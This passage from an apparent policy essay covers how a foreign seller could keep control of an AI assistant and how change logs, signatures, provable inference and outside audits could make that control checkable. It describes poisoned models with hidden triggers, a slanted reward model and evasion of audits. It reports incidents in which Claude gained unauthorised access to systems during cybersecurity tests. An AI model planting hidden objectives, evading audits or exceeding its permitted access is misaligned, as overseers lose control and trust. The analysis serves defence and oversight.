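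ByteDance and affiliates of its investors together own exactly half of TikTok's US company. The affiliates include American firms such as Susquehanna and General Atlantic, so their shares do not count as Chinese. But a firm invested in both companies gains when both do well, so it has little reason to press them to end profitable cooperation.

### Testing the deal against the ban on cooperation

The law also forbids an operational relationship between ByteDance and the venture, whatever the size of ByteDance's stake. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which is to "retrain, test, and update" it on American users' data. ByteDance's own American subsidiaries kept advertising, e-commerce and marketing, and they manage how the American app connects with TikTok elsewhere. Shou Chew, who runs TikTok's global business for ByteDance, sits on the venture's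 board.

Ballou, who represents a former ByteDance employee and two investors in TikTok's competitors, considers each of these a forbidden relationship. The filing also alleges favouritism. Several of the buyers had political or financial ties to the president, and the group paid $14 billion for a business that analysts had valued at $40 billion to $50 billion. A rival group led by the businessman Frank McCourt had offered $20 billion. The low price has another possible explanation, though it would not help the deal's defenders much. If ByteDance kept the algorithm and the advertising business, the price was lower partly because the sale included less of the business.

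Defenders emphasise who runs the system day to day. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, the president found that the venture controls the algorithm's operation, the code and content moderation, while Oracle's American cloud holds sensitive data. A Reuters report carried by Hiru News in July 2026 describes a similar division, in which ByteDance would keep business operations but give up control of data, content and the algorithm.

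The fullest official defence is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's lawyers on whether federal employees may use the app at work. A 2022 law banned TikTok from government devices if ByteDance or a company it owned developed or provided the app. The opinion concludes that owning a company means holding a controlling stake in it, and that the venture therefore belongs to its three managing investors, who together hold 45 per cent, rather than to ByteDance. It also concludes that ByteDance no longer counts as the app's developer, because the venture is retraining the app's most important component.

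Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks this reading of "owned". The reading is defensible, since few people would call a small shareholder in Meta its owner. The argument about development is weaker. A company that retrains a licensed algorithm changes what the algorithm has learned, but somebody else wrote the program and decided what it should predict. By the opinion's logic, a customer who fine-tunes a Chinese model for a week could claim to be its developer.

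The opinion also assumes the point in dispute. It starts from the president's decision that the sale qualifies, and does not mention the algorithm licence or consider whether it is a form of cooperation. Its account of how the venture works comes from a letter by the venture's general counsel, and it includes a caveat that different facts could call its reading into question.

A better defence is that the law forbids cooperation on *operating* an algorithm, which need not include using one that the seller wrote. If ByteDance had handed over a complete copy under a permanent licence and had no further involvement, the venture could fairly claim to operate it alone. The claim fails if ByteDance can end the licence, supplies new versions or lends its engineers. Even on this generous reading, the arrangements for advertising and e-commerce are hard to reconcile with a ban on "any operational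 relationship". But the law leaves that determination to the president, and judges may hesitate to overrule a president on national security.

The deal also looks odd beside the agreement officials rejected in 2022. Both put American data in Oracle's cloud and left ByteDance with rights over the algorithm. The venture improves on the earlier agreement by adding American majority ownership and its own retraining. But Oracle, which would have inspected the code as an outsider under the 2022 proposal, is now a part-owner that would lose money if an inspection took the app offline. The venture does pay outside specialists to audit its security, according to the general counsel's letter.

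### The venture in operation

In the venture's first week, users saw videos in languages they did not speak, could not search for some topics and found videos that appeared to have no viewers. The venture blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre. Some of these faults would look like censorship to a suspicious user, which shows how hard it is to tell manipulation from a breakdown just after a change of owner.

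The most detailed inside account comes from the former employee, identified in Ballou's filing as John Doe. Doe alleges that the venture has too few engineers to run the app and relies on ByteDance's, that the two companies share legal staff, personnel staff and internal software, and that ByteDance staff in China help write searches of American data and often receive the results. The companies also allegedly approved the return of precise location tracking together. Doe has a grievance, having lost a job in the reorganisation and holding ByteDance shares that the sale may have made less valuable, and no court has tested the account.

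The filing also says that in March 2026 the Apple and Google stores listed TikTok Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary, as the app's American publisher, and that Apple's identification number for the app was the same in the United States as in Russia and Pakistan. Anyone can check this claim. The listings suggest that a ByteDance company still releases the software that Americans install, which is itself a means of control. They don't prove that ByteDance picks the videos Americans see, because one app can connect to separately run servers in each country.

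The investors opposing the deal have asked the D.C. Circuit to declare the extensions unlawful and to find that the deal breaks the law (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*). The government responded without addressing the algorithm. It asked the court to dismiss the case because the investors sued too late and have no standing, meaning no injury that entitles them to sue (MLex, *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal*, 2026). On 20 July the court referred that request to the judges who will hear the case (Vamshidhar and Ligon, *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, 2026). If the government wins on standing, the courts may never decide whether a licensed algorithm satisfies the law.

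Meanwhile, the government has acted as though the danger had passed. In *Rescission of M-23-13*, Vought (2026) told agencies on 10 August that employees may use TikTok on government devices. Fox Business' *Trump Cabinet joins TikTok after DOJ clears platform for federal use* reported that most of the Cabinet was expected to open official accounts.

### What the sale of an assistant would have to transfer

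If Congress ordered a Chinese company to sell an assistant popular in the United States, a buyer who received only shares and a brand name would control very little. For the sale to be effective, the seller would have to hand over all the control points, along with the people and records needed to use them.

| What the buyer needs | What it allows the buyer to do | What stays with the seller under a mere licence |
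|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, examine and alter the model without asking | Ownership, and the right to restrict or end the licence |
| Training data and records | Search for poisoned documents; train a successor | Most of the evidence of what the model learned, and from whom |
| Reward models, the programs that score answers in training | Decide which answers training favours | Influence over later rounds of training |
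| Specification and test questions | Define good behaviour and check for it | The standard by which everyone judges the model |
| System prompts, search and tool software | Control answers from outside the weights | A way to steer answers without touching the model |
| Staff | Repair and improve the product | The buyer's dependence on the seller's engineers |
| Update rights, including store accounts and release passwords | Decide what reaches users | The power to change the product overnight |

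Unlike the seller of a factory, the seller of a model's weights can hand them over and still have them. The contract can require the seller to delete its copies, but nobody can be sure that it did. A seller that kept a copy can keep looking for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and one that planted a hidden trigger before the sale still knows what it is. A complete transfer ends the seller's power to make new changes to the model, but the buyer still has to search for old ones.

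The TikTok venture relies on retraining, which would be less effective for an assistant. A feed's ranking system learns largely from what people watch, so months of American viewing could replace much of what it learned before. An assistant gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and further training on American conversations would leave much of what it learned there in place, perhaps including hidden triggers like those in the poisoning experiments.

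Retraining with the seller's reward model could even train the seller's aims back into the assistant. In an invented example, an even-handed answer about Taiwan has a quality of 0.8, and an answer that follows Beijing's line has a quality of 0.7. The seller has secretly built its reward model to add 0.2 to answers of the second kind, so the second answer scores higher, 0.9 to 0.8. If the buyer replaces every training prompt with an American one but keeps the same reward model (changing $D$ but not $r$, in the earlier notation), training still pushes the assistant towards Beijing's line. This would still count as retraining "on U.S. user data", which is what the venture promised.

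A licence that includes future versions brings back the problem Oracle faced in 2022. Suppose the buyer needs 180 days to inspect a new model, can inspect only one at a time, and receives one from the seller every 120 days. The first version reaches users 180 days late, the second 240 and the third 300. Sooner or later the buyer will skip a version, shorten the inspection or release a model nobody has checked. The buyer can avoid this by training its own successor to the model, which requires the data, the staff and a great deal of computing power.

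Staff may be the hardest thing to transfer. In 2024 TikTok told the court that a new team of engineers would need years to learn its source code well enough to maintain it. The buyer could hire the seller's engineers, who already know the code, but changing employers does not protect them from pressure by the seller's government. Doe asked to sue under a false name, fearing what China might do to relatives there.

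The seller's government can also forbid the sale of a product's most important parts. China restricted the export of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and its draft rules of October 2026 would give it a say over some AI models. The D.C. Circuit was not swayed by this difficulty, noting that ByteDance could still sell TikTok's users, brand and other code without the algorithm.

For an assistant, a sale of that kind might be the best outcome for security. The buyer would take over the app, name and customers, and use a model from elsewhere. Nothing the seller had trained would remain in use, so nobody would have to enforce a licence or search for triggers the seller had left in the model. This would have been harder for TikTok because its algorithm was much of its appeal, whereas several companies sell models that can do an assistant's job. Users would notice that their assistant had changed,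 businesses would have to retest their applications, and the seller would get a lower price. If people had chosen the assistant for its model, many would leave.

Officials asked to approve any other kind of sale could first require a three-month trial, during which the seller's staff would lose all access and the buyer would have to fix a fault, retrain the model and release an update alone. If the buyer needed the seller's help, it would not yet control the assistant.

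## Making control auditable without changing the owner

A government can also keep the same owner and require every change to an assistant to leave evidence that outsiders can check. TikTok offered something like this in 2022, and officials refused partly because Oracle could not have read the code as fast as engineers changed it. If each change is well documented, an auditor can check the records and test a sample instead of reading everything. The same rules can bind a domestic owner, whom CFIUS cannot review.

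### Publishing the specification and the prompts

Auditors need a stated standard to compare the assistant with, so the first step is for the company to publish its written specification and system prompts, with dates and old versions. This costs almost nothing. Mowshowitz discovered from such published material alone that OpenAI had moved a rule to a level where users can override it.

A published prompt shows only what the company chose to publish. xAI's public prompt history, which staff updated by hand, omitted the instructions behind Grok's malfunction in July 2025. Deployment software that automatically publishes each prompt as it goes live would reduce such omissions, but it would still miss the prompts that business customers write for their own applications.

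Another weakness of a published specification is that the developer may not follow it in training. Banerjee and Aarne want security standards to cover "model spec attestation", which means proving to users that a developer trained a model on a particular specification, but they offer no method for doing this.

### Approvals, logs and signatures

Under two-person approval, the release software blocks a change until someone other than its author approves it. This can cover prompts, reward signals, tool code and releases, and Banerjee and Aarne would extend it to training datasets and the filters that remove poisoned text. If one employee in a hundred would knowingly pass a malicious change and the software picks reviewers at random, both the author and the reviewer will be such employees in about one change in 10,000. Letting authors pick their own reviewers removes most of this protection,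 because an infiltrator will pick an accomplice or a colleague who approves changes without reading them. An executive who can give orders to both people can also defeat the safeguard.

The company then has to record what happened in a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. A common method chains the entries together:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the newest entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the fingerprint of the log up to the entry before it, and the bars mean the software joins the two. The function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The company could still recompute the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the entries but can later expose a rewritten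 log.

A full record of prompts and code takes little storage, but a full record of training would hold the weights, data and settings at every step, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to exceed storage capacity. A chain of records also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

Logs also help only if someone searches them properly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for seven months before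 finding it. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Signing protects the last step before release. The company computes a digital signature from a file's fingerprint and a secret key, and its servers load only files with a valid signature. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) the most promising defence against a model swap, in which an intruder trains a poisoned copy and replaces the real model with it. Signing requires few resources, but it fails if someone steals the key, and it doesn't detect poisoning that happened before the model was signed. The weights keep changing during training, so there is no fixed file to sign. If training runs were exactly repeatable, an auditor could rerun one and compare the results, but making them repeatable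 remains a research problem.

### One prompt change and its record

Suppose an engineer adds a line to an assistant's system prompt telling it to cite official sources first when users ask about a border dispute. The table shows a hypothetical record of the change.

| Part of the record | Entry | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The old and new prompts in full | Does the new line do what the stated reason requires, and no more? |
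| Reason | Complaints about unreliable sources in news answers | Do the complaints exist, and do they concern this dispute? |
| Author | Engineer A, 3 March, 14:05 | Did A's job include editing this prompt? |
| Approver | Engineer B, picked at random by the software, 14:40 | Did B open the test results before approving? |
| Tests | 400 questions under each prompt; an official source came first in 35 per cent of answers before and 60 per cent after | Do the auditor's own questions give similar results? |
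| Signature | Fingerprint of the new prompt, signed at 14:52 | Does the logged text produce this fingerprint? |
| Release | 5 per cent of users at 15:00, everyone at 18:00 | Do the servers' records show the same times and fingerprint? |

The auditor then compares the record with live behaviour by putting the same 400 questions to the live assistant and to a sealed copy that uses the approved weights, prompt and tools. The auditor needs ordinary accounts that the company cannot recognise. Otherwise the company could show auditors the approved version and everyone else a different one, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

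Suppose the copy cites an official source first in 60 per cent of answers and the live assistant does so in 75 per cent. With 400 answers from each, chance can explain a gap of up to about 7 points, but not 15. The live service might be using a second prompt in some regions, a reordered search index or a different model. The auditor can narrow down the cause by giving the copy the same web pages that the live assistant retrieved. If the gap disappears, the cause is in the search software.

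A match between the approved and running instructions would show only that the company runs what it approved. An instruction to rely on official sources sounds reasonable, but it favours one side in a dispute if that side publishes far more official statements than the other. In July 2025 xAI approved the instruction that told Grok to assume media viewpoints are biased, so even a perfect record would have shown only that the instruction was properly approved, and by whom.

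The log would have been more useful for the unauthorised Grok edit of May 2025. It would have either shown an edit with no approver or lacked the fingerprint of the prompt running on the servers. A program comparing the log with the running prompt every minute could have raised an alarm before any user saw a strange answer about South Africa. The log would also have identified the account used to make the edit, though not necessarily the person, since the password could have been stolen.

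### Proving which version answers

Even with a well-kept public log, a user cannot tell whether an answer came from the signed model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user.

The easiest check is to fingerprint the weights on the serving machines from time to time and compare the result with the signed version. An intruder who controls a machine can make its software return the right fingerprint, so Banerjee and Aarne would prefer a hardware-enforced channel. With hardware attestation, a chip measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key its manufacturer built in. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that this is available now, but that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100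 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Whoever owns the building where the chips are is best placed to carry out such an attack, and that may be the owner a government distrusts.

Another method is to repeat part of the computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves compact fingerprints of the model's internal values as the model writes an answer. A checker with the same weights can run the text through them again and check whether the values match. For a closed assistant, the checker would have to be an auditor the company trusts with its weights.

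Cryptographic proofs avoid that condition. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then supplies a proof that those weights produced a given answer. Until recently, these proofs took too much computation to be practical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best such methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary use. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also called the overhead of existing systems prohibitive and proposed lighter proofs.

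In November, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that cuts the overhead to about 72 times on average and 94 times at the heaviest load they tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

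A company would not have to prove every answer. If auditors choose one answer in 1,000 after the assistant has given it, the extra computing comes to about 7 per cent of the normal cost. The chance of catching a provider that substitutes another model in a fraction $f$ of its answers, when auditors demand $n$ proofs, is:

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a provider cheats on 1 per cent of answers, auditors who check proofs for 500 random answers would have a 99.3 per cent chance of catching it. If it cheats on one answer in a million, the chance falls to 0.05 per cent. Random checks would therefore detect wholesale substitution of the model but miss a special model served only to one ministry. To detect that, the ministry would have to demand proofs for its own traffic.

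A proof about the weights does not reveal a hostile system prompt unless the company also commits to the prompt and the proof covers it. A proof would also be valid for a poisoned model. The code needs checking too. Pogorelec reports that the FlashProve team does not guarantee that its paper, formally verified protocol and running program all match.

### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what the public saw

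Outside auditors need someone to give them access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could assess training pipelines as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The following month Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

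METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with less access. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently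 ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November, METR had more access but could publish less of what it saw. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and let it interview researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the terms in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could at least tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

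Brinsa gives an example of how much a company can hide without writing anything false. Anthropic's public report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator.

These reviews were not designed to find a secret loyalty. Judging by its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives less than a page, in a chapter of more than sixty pages, to the claim that risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. An official worried about tampering would want an audit to start with that claim.

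Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. Its November review found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

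Gyges's stronger point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An owner who slanted an assistant on purpose could end the arrangement. In a mitigation agreement, the company should pay the auditor but have no power to choose or dismiss it.

### Working with a model that nobody can clear

Approvals, logs and signatures belong to what Banerjee and Aarne call infrastructure security, the first of four lines of defence. Banerjee and Aarne would also audit the training data and the finished model. To test the data filters, they suggest planting known malicious documents and checking that they are caught. They also show how good a filter has to be. If an attacker needs to get 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, past a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker must publish a thousand times as much. That is 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029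 per cent of a collection of 100 trillion.

The last line of defence, AI control, assumes that the model may be compromised despite other safeguards. The customer runs it in an isolated environment, gives it narrow tasks, and monitors its output and written reasoning. A ministry could also buy assistants from several developers and have each check the others' work. These measures protect offices where someone monitors the assistant, but they do little for a person at home who asks a chatbot about an election.

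Banerjee and Aarne recommend four actions by the US government:

- **Trial attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team with publicly available tools exposed serious weaknesses in military networks. Companies would volunteer at first, but from the third year large federal contractors might have to take part.
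- **Voluntary security standards.** The lowest of three levels should stop a team of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. The highest should stop a state that commits 1,000 people and close to $1 billion, which nobody yet knows how to do.
- **A centre for sharing intelligence on attacks.** Developers would need a promise that swapping details of data poisoning does not break competition law.
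- **Research programmes** on detecting compromised models, securing infrastructure and AI control.

This plan protects much better against intruders than against owners. A trial attack can show whether a spy could gain access to the reward signal, but the owner's staff are supposed to have access.

### What the law requires

Companies adopt most of these measures by choice. The AI laws that California and New York have passed mainly concern catastrophes. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured. If an employee made an assistant favour one side in a war, the company would not have to report it.

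The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document, for regulators who ask, what the model is "designed to optimise for". Read strictly, that phrase excludes the system prompt. The Act's code of practice is more useful, because developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to give regulators the system prompt and the principles the model is meant to follow. They also agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

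Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and all would have to start again in the new Congress in January.

| Law or proposal | Main duties | Reach over objectives and prompts |
|---|---|---|
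| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Very little; the plan must cover protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Very little |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Document models; test the most capable ones, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Covers what the model optimises for; under the code, also intended behaviour and the system prompt |
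| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Undergo federal evaluations, but with no binding federal safety standards | Depends on what the regulator evaluates |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Weak after release, when a prompt can change in minutes |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Admit government evaluators; accept liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions | Potentially the greatest, if evaluators may inspect prompts, rewards and logs |

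Evaluators inside the company would add the most, because they could watch changes as they happen instead of testing finished models. Limiting their mandate to dangerous capabilities would waste much of that advantage. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, but an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden a good deal of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no new law because of the state laws it would have displaced.

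Incident reporting could cover every control point if the law defined an incident more broadly, such as any unapproved change to a prompt, reward or release that reached users. A company can still miss a breach or decide not to report it, so employees need a way to go around their managers. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) proposes a confidential whistleblower programme that would accept reports of ideological bias or "engineered social agendas" as well as loss of control. The programme would cover cases where managers themselves order the bias, which approvals and logs handle worst.

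### Secrets, attackers and urgent repairs

Companies object that auditors will expose trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's November assessment by saying that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster, though he conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. This argument is fair for training methods but has little force for change-control records, because a rival gains nothing from learning that two people approved a prompt at a particular time. California's approach is a reasonable compromise for other information. A developer may redact its published documents, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

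Openness can also help attackers, but how much varies widely with what is disclosed. Determined users often extract system prompts anyway, so safeguards that depend on keeping the prompts secret are weak. Disclosing how data filters work is riskier, because an attacker can use that knowledge to write poisoned data that gets through. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore split knowledge of the filters among separate teams even inside the company, although this would reduce productivity somewhat. Giving six evaluators nearly the same access as employees also gives a foreign intelligence service six more people it could recruit or steal passwords from.

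The objection about slow security fixes is strongest where the rules require an outside audit before every release. If a model starts leaking private data at night, waiting weeks for an auditor would do far more harm than releasing an unaudited repair. A second engineer on call can approve a repair in minutes. Outside auditors can examine it afterwards, and the software can withdraw it after 48 hours unless a full review has approved it. Staff may start using the emergency route for ordinary changes, so auditors should count how often they do. Two emergencies among 300 changes would be normal, but 90 would suggest that staff were routinely bypassing the ordinary approval process.

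## Guarding against control by one's own government

A government that can reject an assistant's owner, inspect its prompts and delay its updates is close to controlling the assistant. Officials who call that control a strategic asset because they want to keep it from a foreign state may end up using it themselves. An agency could do so without spies or poisoned data by attaching a condition to a contract or licence. The company would then change the assistant through its ordinary update pipeline, with all the usual approvals.

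CFIUS's three elements fit this case too, though the committee never applies them to its own government. The government almost always has the capability, because the company's staff and offices are within its jurisdiction. Its intent can change with an election. Vulnerability depends on what the law lets officials demand and what they can do to a company that refuses, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

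### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used versions called Claude Gov. The terms for these versions were looser than the public's and allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

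That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It kept the one on weapons because it thought Claude was too unreliable for a task in which mistakes kill people. It kept the one on surveillance because, it argued, existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy more location records than its staff could ever read, and a model could use them to profile everyone they cover.

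On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

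The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI soon announced an agreement with the Pentagon that prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI can enforce those limits only by ending the contract, which Anthropic had also assumed it was free to do.

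Most of the government's leverage came from the ban on contractors. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Government lawyers later narrowed the ban by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company.

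### Two courts disagree

The department relied on two supply-chain laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Danger it covers | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A supplier may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
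| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California the department relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The technical evidence contradicted this. Once a Claude model is on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what soldiers type. An update has to replace the whole model, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. Anthropic therefore controlled how the model was trained, but the department had the final decision on releasing updates.

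Government lawyers then backed away from the claim of remote access and based their case on distrust of Anthropic, which they feared might secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into a future version of Claude. The fear has some basis, since a model with a hidden objective can pass ordinary tests. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

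The D.C. Circuit saw more cause for concern than Lin did. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reproduces much of the majority opinion, by Judge Gregory Katsas. He wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had given little weight to what appear to be some of the same episodes. In one, a health agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic promptly fixed the problem. In another, an executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection.

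Both judges inferred the government's motive from what it had previously tolerated. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, so the cause must have been the refusal (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). Lin thought it must have been the public criticism, because the department had accepted the two limits for two years. Neither inference is strong, because the ultimatum, the refusal and the publicity all came within a few days. The department's papers better support Lin's inference. Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

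The third judge on the D.C. panel, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". She argued that because the word appears in a list that begins with sabotage, it should mean deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The majority accepted a broader sense that would also cover turning a doorknob. Every developer controls its model's design and trains it to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, a company that openly announces a limit can be a supply-chain risk in the same legal sense as one that hides a backdoor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own statements about the law show it had other threats in mind.

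For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin, however, held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction against the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major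 cases since 2018.

### Who should set the terms for military use

The government's argument is stronger than its social media posts made it seem. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not the directors of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more carefully that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system, and that Lin gave this too little weight. An officer planning an operation needs to know in advance what the software will refuse, so the uncertainty exists even if the supplier intends no sabotage. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer also spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*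 (2026).

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, as Lin held it was free to do, but not a reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to write its payroll software. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, sees a wider problem in officials making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them online.

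"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and Anthropic's objection on surveillance was that the law had gaps. Duffy argues that Congress should settle such questions, rather than a company's terms of service or an executive official. During the crisis, four senior senators wrote to both sides asking them to keep talking. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would address the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic much better than a contract clause that leaves everything to the Pentagon.

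The dispute concerned what soldiers may do with Claude and did not directly involve what Claude tells the public. It is good evidence that a government will punish a developer over limits on a model's use, but a purchasing order signed seven months earlier is better evidence of pressure on a model's answers.

### Pressure on viewpoints

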